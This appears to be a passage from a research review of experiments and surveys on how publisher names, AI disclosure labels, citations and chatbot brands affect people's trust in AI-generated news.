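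The wording mattered a good deal for message credibility. Out of seven, participants rated the story 5.0 when it was described as "influenced," 4.4 as "assisted" and 3.9 as "generated." The wording made no significant difference to source credibility, on which Reuters scored 5.2 and a marketing company's blog 4.6. Reuters therefore remained credible even among people who doubted the story. But on average, participants found the story about as credible on the blog as under Reuters's name, although the effect of the wording differed slightly between the two.

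This differs somewhat from the trust transfer that supporters of trusted names expect, in which the name makes AI text more believable. Dias and colleagues' results suggest one reason why Reuters' name didn't do that. A short item about a fashion trend is plausible wherever it appears, so the name could do little to make it more believable. The result might have been different for a report of a chemical leak.

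Before reading the story, participants rated their warmth towards Big Valley Marketing at 64 out of 100 and towards Reuters at 62. Reuters' higher score for source credibility therefore probably reflects a belief that news agencies are more expert than marketing companies, rather than a general liking for Reuters. People who thought AI was good at writing, editing and checking news also gave the source higher scores. Self-rated skill with AI didn't predict ratings, and Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that the researchers had expected it to matter more.

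Every version in Merle and colleagues' experiment mentioned AI, so they can't say whether Reuters would have scored higher with no notice. Experiments that include an unlabelled version are a better guide to the average effect of AI disclosure labels. Merle and colleagues also dropped 85 of their original 500 participants for failing to recall the notice or the type of outlet. Their results therefore describe people who noticed both, while many people who skim the news on a phone notice neither. The three terms also describe different amounts of human work. Readers who trust "influenced" more than "generated" may be sensibly judging how much a person checked, so a publisher that chose the gentler word only for its tone would be misleading them.

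### Health and government sources

Experiments on health information give mixed results. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which 543 people read corrections of false health claims. Corrections attributed to a government health authority were more effective than those attributed to an AI chatbot or to no particular source, apparently because people found the authority more credible. The review also describes a smaller experiment by Xie and Li, in which 120 people found it harder to detect AI-generated health news when it came from an authoritative source.

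In other experiments, the name had little effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (2025) compared existing anti-vaping advertisements from official health agencies with ones made using AI and young people's help. Young people rated the AI-made advertisements slightly higher on four of five measures of effectiveness, and labels giving the source made no significant difference. About a quarter of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the label, but the result was much the same among those who passed. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026), an experiment with 828 people on nutrition advice, reports that people often overlooked the source and that it rarely changed their ratings even when they noticed it.

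These experiments gave people different tasks. Someone reading a correction has to decide whom to believe if it contradicts what she already thinks, while an advertisement against vaping or a paragraph about vegetables leaves her much less to decide. Names may plausibly matter more when readers face a conflict, and Dias and colleagues' experiments on clashing headlines fit this idea. But these health studies were not designed to test it, and they also differ in audience and format.

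None of these results settles what happens when a health agency puts its own name on a chatbot. Xu and colleagues treated the authority and the chatbot as alternatives, but a citizen who uses an agency's chatbot gets both at once. The agency's reputation might make up for doubts about the AI, or those doubts might reduce trust in the agency.

### What identical text cannot show

When researchers keep the text constant, they can be confident that a difference in ratings comes from the name, but they can't tell whether the better-rated name deserved its rating.

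In the first section's example, Paper A's AI summaries are accurate 95 times in 100 and Paper B's are accurate 70 times in 100. Suppose a researcher prints the same summary under both names and asks people how likely it is to be accurate. A reader who answers 95% for Paper A and 70% for Paper B is swayed entirely by the name, and she is also perfectly calibrated. A reader who answers 82% for both looks unbiased in the experiment, but he trusts Paper A too little by 13 points and Paper B too much by 12. A publisher's record is evidence about the text it publishes, and readers who can't check the text are mistaken to ignore it.

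Experiments with identical text therefore show roughly how much a name changes people's trust. To find out whether that trust is well placed, researchers would also have to measure the accuracy of each institution's AI output. To test whether trust transfers appropriately, they would have to vary that accuracy too. Liu and Wei did neither, nor did Merle and colleagues. Dias and colleagues came closer by including both true and false headlines, and the publisher's name didn't help people tell them apart. Their study was not about AI, but a large experiment on AI search also varied quality.

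### Citations in AI answers

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. All the answers came from Google's AI Overviews, but some participants saw them presented as ordinary search results and others as AI output. Within the AI group, some participants saw answers with references and links. Some of those references were accurate, and others were broken or made up.

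Li and Aral found that, on average, people trusted the same answer less when they thought AI had produced it. This finding is less secure than their others because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when they reran their tests by a different method. Adding references raised people's trust in the AI answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented references did so just as much as real ones.

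Participants could have discovered that the references were faulty by clicking the links. Those who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw AI answers without them, but the faulty references did not measurably reduce trust. References had a bigger effect on people without a college degree and on people who didn't work in technology, who may be less used to checking AI answers.

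References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police. They had no significant effect on the questions about gun control, immigration, healthcare, taxes, vaccines or climate change. Perhaps many people already had firm views on some of these topics, though that is a less convincing explanation for the vaccine question, which was about a vaccination schedule.

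Li and Aral did not vary which institutions the references named, so their experiment can't show whether a reference to the BBC earns more trust than one to an unknown blog. It does show that people can treat the mere presence of references as a mark of quality. This is a problem for the claim that a trusted name protects readers, at least for cited answers, because readers may still believe a sentence that cites a newspaper when the link is broken. Auditors have measured how often real AI assistants cite sources that don't support their answers.

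The same experiment also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in different passages. The highlighting lowered trust even when it included passages marked as highly certain, and lowered it further when it showed only the uncertain ones. On this evidence, a search company that wants people to trust its answers gains more by adding references, even poor ones, than by showing uncertainty.

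AI answers were already common when Li and Aral ran 11,372 Google searches across seven countries. The answers appeared for 51% of health searches and 56% of general knowledge searches, but 5% of shopping searches. If people defer to references, they will often do so on subjects where a mistake matters.

### ChatGPT as a trusted name

Some people may trust the name of an AI product itself. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate how accurate 21 political headlines were. One group saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline, from accurate to inaccurate. Another saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies news by political leaning. The rest saw either reversed Ground News labels or no label.

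The Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. ChatGPT did more to make people willing to share a headline. Its effect was similar for liberals, moderates and conservatives, while Ground News had less influence on conservatives. The likes and shares displayed with each headline made no significant difference.

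Average ratings are a poor way to compare ChatGPT with the Ground News labels. ChatGPT called some headlines accurate and others inaccurate, and people raised or lowered their ratings to match, so much of its influence cancels out in the average. The Ground News labels raised ratings more uniformly. They described politics rather than accuracy, but people seem to have taken a label as a sign that the headline was sound. Even the deliberately reversed labels raised average ratings, much as the invented references did in Li and Aral's experiment.

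The experiment therefore doesn't compare AI and institutions fairly. A verdict on a headline's accuracy naturally changes people's views of that accuracy more than a note about the headline's political leaning does. A better experiment would have compared ChatGPT's verdicts with those of an established fact-checking organisation or a newspaper. Hoq and colleagues also measured how closely people followed ChatGPT's verdicts, not how often those verdicts were right.

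Still, ChatGPT's similar effect across the political spectrum may matter, because an institution's name can protect only people who trust it. Someone who trusts no newspaper might accept the same facts from an AI assistant, which would help them if the assistant is accurate but mislead them if it isn't.

### AI models respond to names too

Outlets' names also affect how AI models judge news. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve language models pairs of news stories that meant the same thing but carried different outlets' names, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. The larger models tended to have strong preferences, and they mostly favoured the same outlets. In a further test with real coverage of 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked, and instructing them not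 to favour any source did little to stop this. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found something similar in models that read screenshots of news pages. In one model, changing a distrusted masthead to a trusted one moved the credibility judgment about 1.8 times as much as changing a badly sourced article to a well-sourced one. Across seven models the ratio ranged from 0.4 to 3.4. The first model's ranking of eight outlets largely matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, though it overrated the *Daily Mail*. Telling that model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the masthead's influence by 89%. Khan and colleagues' instruction worked much less well, perhaps because the tasks and the wording differed. Neither paper tested the strongest models now on sale. If those behave similarly, an outlet's reputation could make an AI assistant more likely to pick its story and readers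 more likely to believe the assistant's version of it.

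## Experiments on AI disclosure labels

Researchers isolate the effect of an AI disclosure label with the same method as in the experiments on names. Everyone reads the same text, but only a randomly chosen group sees the label.

The size of a disclosure label's effect depends on what researchers measure. Some ask about message credibility, usually how accurate the article is, and others ask about source credibility, usually how trustworthy the outlet is. Still others record whether people subscribe, share the story or look up its sources.

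Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, pooled 30 experiments in which people judged news attributed to a machine. On average, people found it slightly less credible than news by a human author. Their broader evaluations did not differ overall, but they rated the machine-attributed news more negatively when it covered social or political matters and when a machine had actually written it. The paper appeared online in February 2024, so few of its experiments can have used text from a modern language model.

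### Belief in the article and trust in the outlet

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2025) gave 1,483 Americans one of three stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. An AI start-up had generated all three, and the byline named a made-up outlet, "Intelligent Press." Half the readers saw a note above the story saying that the outlet had used AI to generate it.

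Readers who saw the note rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who didn't. But the two groups gave the article almost the same ratings for accuracy (2.03 and 2.06 on a four-point scale) and fairness.

The label did little harm among readers who also saw a list of links to the news reports the AI had drawn on. Such a list shows that the story rests on somebody's reporting, so this reaction is sensible if readers look at the list, but they may not. In Li and Aral's experiment on AI search, broken and invented references raised trust as much as real ones did.

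People who trusted news in general and knew most about how journalists work marked the outlet down most. People who distrusted news hardly reacted, perhaps because they already had little trust in it. This is a problem for newspapers, since the people most sensitive to the label probably resemble their subscribers more than their critics. But Intelligent Press had no record for readers to weigh against the label, unlike a newspaper they have read for years.

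Most experiments on AI disclosure labels recruit volunteers through websites that pay people to take surveys. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from a panel that a survey firm recruits by selecting postal addresses at random. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, on a page that resembled the BBC's news site. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

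The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale. It also slightly lowered people's interest in learning more about the policy. It didn't change their support for basic income or their worry about misinformation in online news.

Before reading the article, half the sample read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. The explanation reduced the penalty by 0.16 points, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to increase the penalty. This implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. When they ran the survey in mid-2024, 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused much of the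 penalty, the penalty may have shrunk since.

The American label lowered people's ratings of the outlet but not of the article, while the British label lowered their ratings of the article. Wang and colleagues didn't ask about the outlet. One possible reason for the difference is that the American label described what the news organisation had done, while the British one described the report, and people may mark down whatever a label draws their attention to.

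Two smaller experiments support the finding about outlets. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found among 207 people that an AI label lowered source credibility whatever the topic, but reduced willingness to share only for political stories. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, compared labels that each named a particular task AI had done. All the labels made the news seem less trustworthy to the 683 participants, some more than others.

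### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested an explanation for the penalty in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, almost 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half true and half false, presented in the style of a Facebook post with no publisher's name. Each story had one headline written by a person and one by ChatGPT, and each participant saw one of the two at random.

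The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered people's ratings of headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points on average. A "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points, so people didn't treat AI text as simply untrue. The AI label had the same effect on headlines written by people as on those written by ChatGPT. The quality of the writing didn't cause the drop, because without labels people rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

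In the second experiment, about 3,000 Americans and Britons saw ten headlines, and some of them first read a definition of "AI-generated." Altay and Gilardi told one group that a journalist had chosen the topic and written the article, and that AI had then improved its clarity and style. They told another group that AI had written a first draft from sources the journalist supplied. With either definition, the penalty for the label disappeared. When the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the penalty was 0.08 points on a six-point scale, about the same as the 0.10 points with no definition.

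People who read no definition therefore behaved as if the label meant that AI had done everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked what "AI-generated" means, people agreed most with the answer that AI wrote the whole article.

This account explains the penalty on belief convincingly, but it explains trust in the outlet less well. The headlines had no publisher, so readers had no outlet to judge. In Mattis and colleagues' experiment, even labels saying AI was used for only one task lowered the news's perceived trustworthiness. Readers may accept that an article is accurate because a journalist wrote it and still dislike a newsroom that uses AI for anything. The definitions also worked under more favourable conditions than a newspaper can offer, because Altay and Gilardi showed them twice and quizzed participants on them in between.

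### Telling true from false

A label would help readers judge AI text if it lowered their belief in false articles more than in true ones. Altay and Gilardi found that their label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, making people a little more sceptical of both. They recommend that platforms label false AI content as false.

In spring 2024, Lin and Zhang (2026, *Visible sources and invisible risks*) showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all of them, four from accurate articles and four from rumours that experts had debunked. Lin and Zhang labelled some posts at random with a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI."

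The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by 0.71. Lin and Zhang's estimates imply that people rated unlabelled true posts about 0.84 points above unlabelled false ones. This gap vanished among labelled posts, so people could no longer tell the true ones from the false ones.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds like a fact, and also with coldness, which counts against a careful explanation. They add that Chinese audiences tend to view AI favourably. Some of their results fit this. On food safety, the notice helped the false posts less among people with more negative attitudes to AI.

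I would want to see this result repeated before relying on it.

The effect on false posts is several times larger than the label effects in the other experiments, but it is based on four posts. Lin and Zhang chose them because a trial group found them hard to believe, which left their ratings more room to rise than to fall.

Experiments with images point in a similar direction, though the results are less alarming. According to the review in *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026), Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images. But people also began to treat the label, or its absence, as a sign of whether the claim was true, so they became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

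A label might still be useful if it made people more cautious about being persuaded. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by the model GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies that few people held firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

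The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Almost 95% of people shown the AI label believed it, yet their support moved by nearly the same amount as that of people shown no label (a difference of 0.11 points). The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how accurate they rated the message or how willing they were to share it. The phrase "expert AI model" is more flattering than the labels newspapers use, which may explain why accuracy ratings fell in Britain but not here. However, the British label, which only named ChatGPT, didn't change support for basic income either.

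It seems people can rate an AI article as slightly less accurate without giving its argument less weight. If so, a newspaper that labels an AI explainer containing an error is honest about how it made the text, but many readers will still believe the error.

### How much a label should say

Giving readers more detail about how AI was used might stop them from assuming the worst about "AI-generated" articles. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a laboratory study of 40 people, and analysed the 34 who had noticed the labels every time. Everyone first read four articles without a label. In two later sessions, they read articles with either a one-line label or a detailed one, which listed what AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. After each session, they decided whether they would subscribe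 to the fictional outlet.

Participants chose to subscribe 50% of the time with no label, 44% with a one-line label and 28% with a detailed one. These percentages come from small samples (the 28% is 10 decisions out of 36), and the overall difference between no label and the detailed label fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was statistically significant only for articles that AI had largely written.

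Participants could also spend tokens to see an article's source. They did so for 31% of unlabelled articles, 42% of those with a one-line label and 46% of those with a detailed one. In interviews, most said they had looked because the topic interested them, so the higher rates may not reflect vigilance. Trust mattered more to their decisions about subscribing. Of the 34 participants, 22 said they preferred the detailed label, although people subscribed least when they saw it.

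Altay and Gilardi's definitions removed a penalty, while Prajod and colleagues' details seem to have added one. The wording of the labels may explain the difference. For lightly edited articles, the one-line label said only that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process." The detailed label mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking, so its readers learned of more AI use as well as more human review. Detail probably reduces the penalty when AI did less than readers had assumed, and increases it when AI did more.

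### Labels in working newsrooms

Trusting News, an American organisation that trains journalists to earn public trust, has tested labels on newsrooms' own audiences. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a project that Toff helped to run with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms labelled stories for which they had used AI, for instance to summarise or translate. A journalist had reviewed the AI's work every time, and the newsrooms noted this on most of the labels. Each label included an invitation for readers to take a survey.

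Of those who did, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to. Unlike the results of most experiments, these figures come from real readers of real stories. But there was no comparison group that saw the stories without a label. People who click through to a survey about AI also probably have strong feelings about it, and 30% of the respondents thought news organisations should never use it.

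Another problem is that people had to judge whether the label made them more or less likely to trust the story they had just read. To answer, they had to imagine how much they would have trusted it without the label, and people are not very good at this. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% predicted that AI labels would make headlines seem less accurate to them, but the labels lowered actual ratings by only a few points.

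Trusting News and Toff also ran two experiments with unlabelled comparison groups. The first had 3,995 participants and an invented outlet. Labels saying that journalists had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents lowered ratings of the outlet's trustworthiness by a small but significant amount. The drop for AI-drafted stories was not significant, which is odd because drafting is the more drastic use. Among the labels that disclosed AI use, confidence in the outlet rose as the label added how AI was used, that a human had checked the work, and why AI was used. Confidence was highest with no label or with a label saying that no AI was involved. The finding about detail differs from Prajod and colleagues' result. It comes from about a hundred times as many people, but they gave ratings rather than deciding whether to subscribe.

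The two methods also gave different results for people who trust news. In the newsroom survey, people who trusted news in general felt better about the labels than people who distrusted it. In the experiment, the people who trusted news most lost the most confidence when they saw a label. Perhaps they approve of disclosure but are disappointed to learn that AI was used.

The second experiment had 2,008 participants and used real articles under the names of Swiss Info and *USA Today*, with labels for AI translation or AI summaries. Neither label significantly lowered trust. This is consistent with reputation protecting trust, but the experiment cannot show that the outlets' reputations were responsible. The uses of AI were also milder than in the first experiment, and the labels linked to each outlet's AI policy.

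Trusting News found that more than 80% of people noticed labels at the bottom of the article or beside it, but only 44% noticed labels that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon. The organization suggests that a label people must click on could be a good compromise, because it informs those who want to know without alarming the rest. But if the label avoids alarming people because most of them miss it, it also fails to inform them.

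### When readers suspect AI anyway

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, measured behaviour with a larger sample than Prajod and colleagues had. They showed 2,870 British adults a real article from the academic news site *The Conversation* about protests in California. The article carried either the original agency photograph, with or without its credit, or a closely matched image from the AI tool DALL·E, with or without a label. Participants chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter, then said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

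| What participants saw | Thought the image was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor its label significantly changed how many people wanted the newsletter. The experiment was large enough to rule out average effects larger than about 5 to 8 percentage points. Smaller effects could still matter to a publisher with thin margins.

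People who *believed* that the image came from AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter, and they rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar margin. This was true even of those who had seen the real photograph. Almost half the people who saw that photograph without a credit thought it was fake, and crediting the agency barely reduced that share.

Belief was not randomly assigned, though, and Adena and colleagues asked about the image only after people had decided on the newsletter. Someone who found the article dull or slanted might turn down the newsletter and then, when forced to answer yes or no, guess that the picture was fake. In that case, her dislike of the article caused both answers. To address this problem, Adena and colleagues also looked only at the extra suspicion that the random label had created. By this method, suspicion still lowered ratings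 of the outlet's quality, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

So the 10-point figure is probably an upper bound on suspicion's effect on demand. The effect on the outlet's standing is better established, though some of it may come from the misunderstanding that Altay and Gilardi identified. One participant who read the label under the image assumed that AI had written the whole article.

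Learning that AI helped produce the news can also make people curious. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) showed short excerpts of political news to 599 German-speaking Swiss people. The excerpts were written by journalists, rewritten by ChatGPT or generated by ChatGPT, and people rated all three kinds about equally for quality. After learning that AI had been involved, people who had read the AI excerpts were more willing to read on than people who had read the journalists' excerpts. They were no more willing to read AI news in the future, so their interest may fade as the novelty wears off.

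### Whether disclosure punishes honesty

The simplest argument for labels is that readers want them. More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants said that news organisations should tell readers when they use AI, and 94% of people in earlier research by Trusting News wanted transparency about it. Readers also need to know which texts involved AI to match their trust in a newspaper's AI output to its accuracy. If they can't tell AI summaries from those written by reporters, they can't learn which are more accurate.

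Institutions also have a self-interested reason to disclose AI use, since they may lose more trust if people discover it later. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages, disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. The institution kept its credibility, however. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source substantially less. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), with 997 people, reports a similar pattern. An AI byline at the start made no significant difference to credibility, while revealing AI use later lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. Both are short summaries of conference papers, and the second reports its results as preliminary.

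Critics reply that labels penalize outlets that admit to using AI, while a rival that uses the same tool and keeps quiet loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Toff and Simon call this the dilemma of disclosure. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. LeeYouk and Karahalios also interviewed a producer of financial content who had not disclosed AI edits to magazine images for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

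Toff and Simon's figures give a rough idea of how tempting it is for publishers to conceal their use of AI. Their label lowered trust in the outlet by 0.4 points from 5.9. If exposure would destroy all 5.9 points, a publisher that cared only about its trust rating would still do better to conceal its use of AI unless the chance of exposure was above 0.4/5.9, or about 7%. If exposure would destroy half the outlet's trust, the threshold would be about 14%. Participants in *The disclosure dilemma* did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it and the writing was professional, so many publishers could expect to go undetected.

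This calculation may overstate how much disclosure hurts an outlet. The 0.4-point figure comes from an unknown outlet, labels lower belief by a few percent of the scale, and Adena and colleagues found no significant effect on newsletter requests. Omitting a label can also hurt an outlet, because readers who see no label don't necessarily assume that no AI was used. Almost half of those who saw *The Conversation*'s real photograph without a credit thought it was fake. An outlet that uses no AI can suffer because other outlets use it, much as Tirole's newcomers suffer from their group's bad reputation.

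If every publisher had to label AI text, honest publishers would no longer be at a disadvantage to competitors that kept quiet about using AI. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that trust would still fall, but for every publisher that used AI. The rule would also need enforcement. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit in which four large social networks labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard markers of AI origin.

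A more serious complaint is that labels reduce trust in AI-generated text however carefully it was checked. If a newspaper that checks every sentence and a website that checks none both print "AI-generated," readers will mark them down equally. Adding that a human reviewed the text seems to help, but the careless website can claim that too. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* concedes that disclosure alone may not be enough to build trust.

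A label helps readers tell careful publishers from careless ones only if it includes a claim that outsiders could check. Trusting News offers newsrooms sample wording for an investigation in which AI helped analyse state government records. The sample includes a statement that the reporters then went back through the records by hand. Anyone who doubts that can request the same records and look for mistakes.

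## Surveys: whom people trust with AI news and whom they blame for its errors

The label experiments recorded how people react to one article on a screen. Pollsters have asked far more people broader questions, including whom they trust with AI news and whom they blame when it is wrong. The answers are poor predictors of how anyone will treat a particular story, but they cover dozens of countries and provide most of the evidence on blame.

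### Trust in news and in chatbots

The largest of these surveys is the Digital News Report, which the Reuters Institute at Oxford University publishes every year. The 2026 edition covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, with about 2,000 in each. According to the Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 37% of respondents trust most news most of the time. That is the lowest figure since the Institute began asking in 2015, after three years at 40%. The figure is 25% in the United States and 15% among right-leaning Americans.

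Trust in well-known outlets has held up better. In the five countries where trust in news fell most, it fell much further than trust in any single news brand. This is partly because more people now get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51%), and they trust the news on those networks less. Their opinion of "the news" can therefore fall while their opinion of a particular newspaper stays the same. The Reuters Institute also points to politicians' attacks on journalists and to a wider loss of trust in institutions.

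This mildly supports the claim that a trusted name protects readers. In Tirole's model, a group's bad reputation hurts its honest members because outsiders know too little about each one's record. News audiences seem able to tell outlets apart, at least the most widely used ones. It is unclear whether they would do the same for a small local paper.

Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people call chatbots their main source of news. Just 20% trust news from chatbots, about the same as for news on social media (22%). A chapter of the same report, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

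These figures are consistent. Of every 1,000 people, about 100 use chatbots for news, and 44 of those users trust them. About 153 of the other 900 people also trust them, which makes roughly 20% overall. So more than half of the people who use chatbots for news don't say they trust them.

The Reuters Institute thinks trust plays a large part in whether people start using chatbots for news. Asking a chatbot for news is still a deliberate choice, and someone who doubts the answers has little reason to ask. On social media, people come across news while doing something else, and the Institute finds a much weaker link there between trust and use. Going by the numbers above, 22% of people who trust chatbot news use it, compared with 7% of everyone else.

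The Institute also takes the gap as a sign that users think chatbots perform reasonably well. They may, but their good opinion could be based on speed and clear prose, since someone who asks about a strike in another country seldom finds out whether the answer was right. Users are also unusually interested in news, with 38% of them in the survey's keenest group of news followers, compared with 22% of all respondents.

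To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they first tried a chatbot. If users are more trusting only because sceptics stay away, trust among users should fall as sceptics start using chatbots. If using a chatbot makes people trust it more, trust will spread with use even if the answers get no more accurate.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% say they have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Readers who do this no longer rely on a newspaper's name as assurance that its text is reliable, and want the AI to assess the newspaper.

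### Comfort with AI in the newsroom

The Digital News Report's AI questions mostly concern chatbots. The best source for opinions on newsrooms' own use of AI is *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), a survey of about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. It found that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a journalist.

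People accept AI most readily for work that readers don't see. With some human oversight, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar and 53% with translation. The share fell to 41% for writing headlines, 30% for rewriting an article for different audiences, 26% for making a realistic image when no photograph exists, and 19% for an artificial presenter or author.

The wording of these questions affects the answers. While 33% of people were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article under some human oversight, only 21% were comfortable with news made "mostly by AI with some human oversight," which is nearly the same thing. Perhaps "mostly by AI" makes people picture an empty newsroom.

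Simon and colleagues also asked how news made mostly by AI would compare with a journalist's work. People who expected it to be cheaper to make outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 39 percentage points. Those who expected it to be less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected it to be more trustworthy by 19 points. Expectations about accuracy were also negative on balance, but only by 2 points, too small a gap to mean much. In Toff and Simon's study, an AI label similarly led American readers to rate the outlet lower but the article just as accurate. Many people seem to object to AI news for reasons other than errors. One may be a suspicion that AI saves publishers money and gives readers little in return.

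Most of these respondents had little experience of the AI news they were judging. In the week before the survey, 60% had not seen an AI summary, chatbot, audio version or video version on a news site. Only 15% said they often or always suspect that an unlabelled story involved AI. Suspicion was far more common in Adena and colleagues' experiment, but its participants had to answer yes or no about one picture.

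Familiarity with AI has not yet changed people's minds about AI news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the successor to Simon and colleagues' survey, adds Australia, Finland and Norway. Abu-Fadel (2026) cites its findings in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. In the past week, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025, but the share comfortable with news made entirely by AI was still 12%. The change of countries makes the comparison rough, but the rise in use is large.

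People who trust the news might also trust a newsroom's AI. The nearest evidence is on whether people believe editors check AI output. On average, 33% thought editors always or often do so before publishing, compared with 57% of people who strongly trust the news in their country and 19% of those who strongly distrust it. Simon and colleagues did not publish comfort with AI by level of trust, and people who trust the news more are not necessarily more comfortable with AI. In Trusting News's experiment, the people who trusted news most lost the most confidence when they saw an AI label.

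Hardly any of these respondents have watched an editor check anything, so their belief comes mostly from what they already thought of journalists. This is trust transfer, and there is no sign that it is appropriate. If a newspaper stopped checking its AI text, readers would keep assuming it did until somebody exposed it. Outlets may be able to influence this assumption by talking about what they do. In Denmark, where publishers have promoted their responsible use of AI, belief in regular checking rose by six points in a year.

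In the same survey, 43% expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets would use AI, and 28% expected small ones, but the question named no outlets. The Digital News Report does collect trust ratings for named outlets, but each rating covers the outlet as a whole. Neither survey therefore shows whether the public expects fewer errors from the BBC's AI summaries than from a tabloid's. A survey could ask people how many of an outlet's AI summaries, out of a hundred, they expect to be accurate. Researchers could then compare the answers with an audit of that outlet to see who over-trusts it.

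### Trust in technology brands

Simon and colleagues asked about AI products by name. Across the six countries, 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Google's Gemini and 12% each for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Much of ChatGPT's lead comes from its fame, because people who have never heard of a product cannot say they trust it. The last column below shows the share who trust each product divided by the share who had heard of it.

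| Product | Had heard of it | Trust it | Distrust it | Trust it, among those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73% | 29% | 17% | 40% |
| Google Gemini | 50% | 18% | 11% | 36% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 32% | 12% | 7% | 38% |
| Meta AI | 46% | 12% | 15% | 26% |

On this measure ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are nearly level. Google and Microsoft were well known long before OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but their reputations seem to have given their assistants no advantage. Meta's reputation may have hurt its assistant. The comparison is rough, since people who have heard of Copilot probably know more about technology than people who have heard only of ChatGPT.

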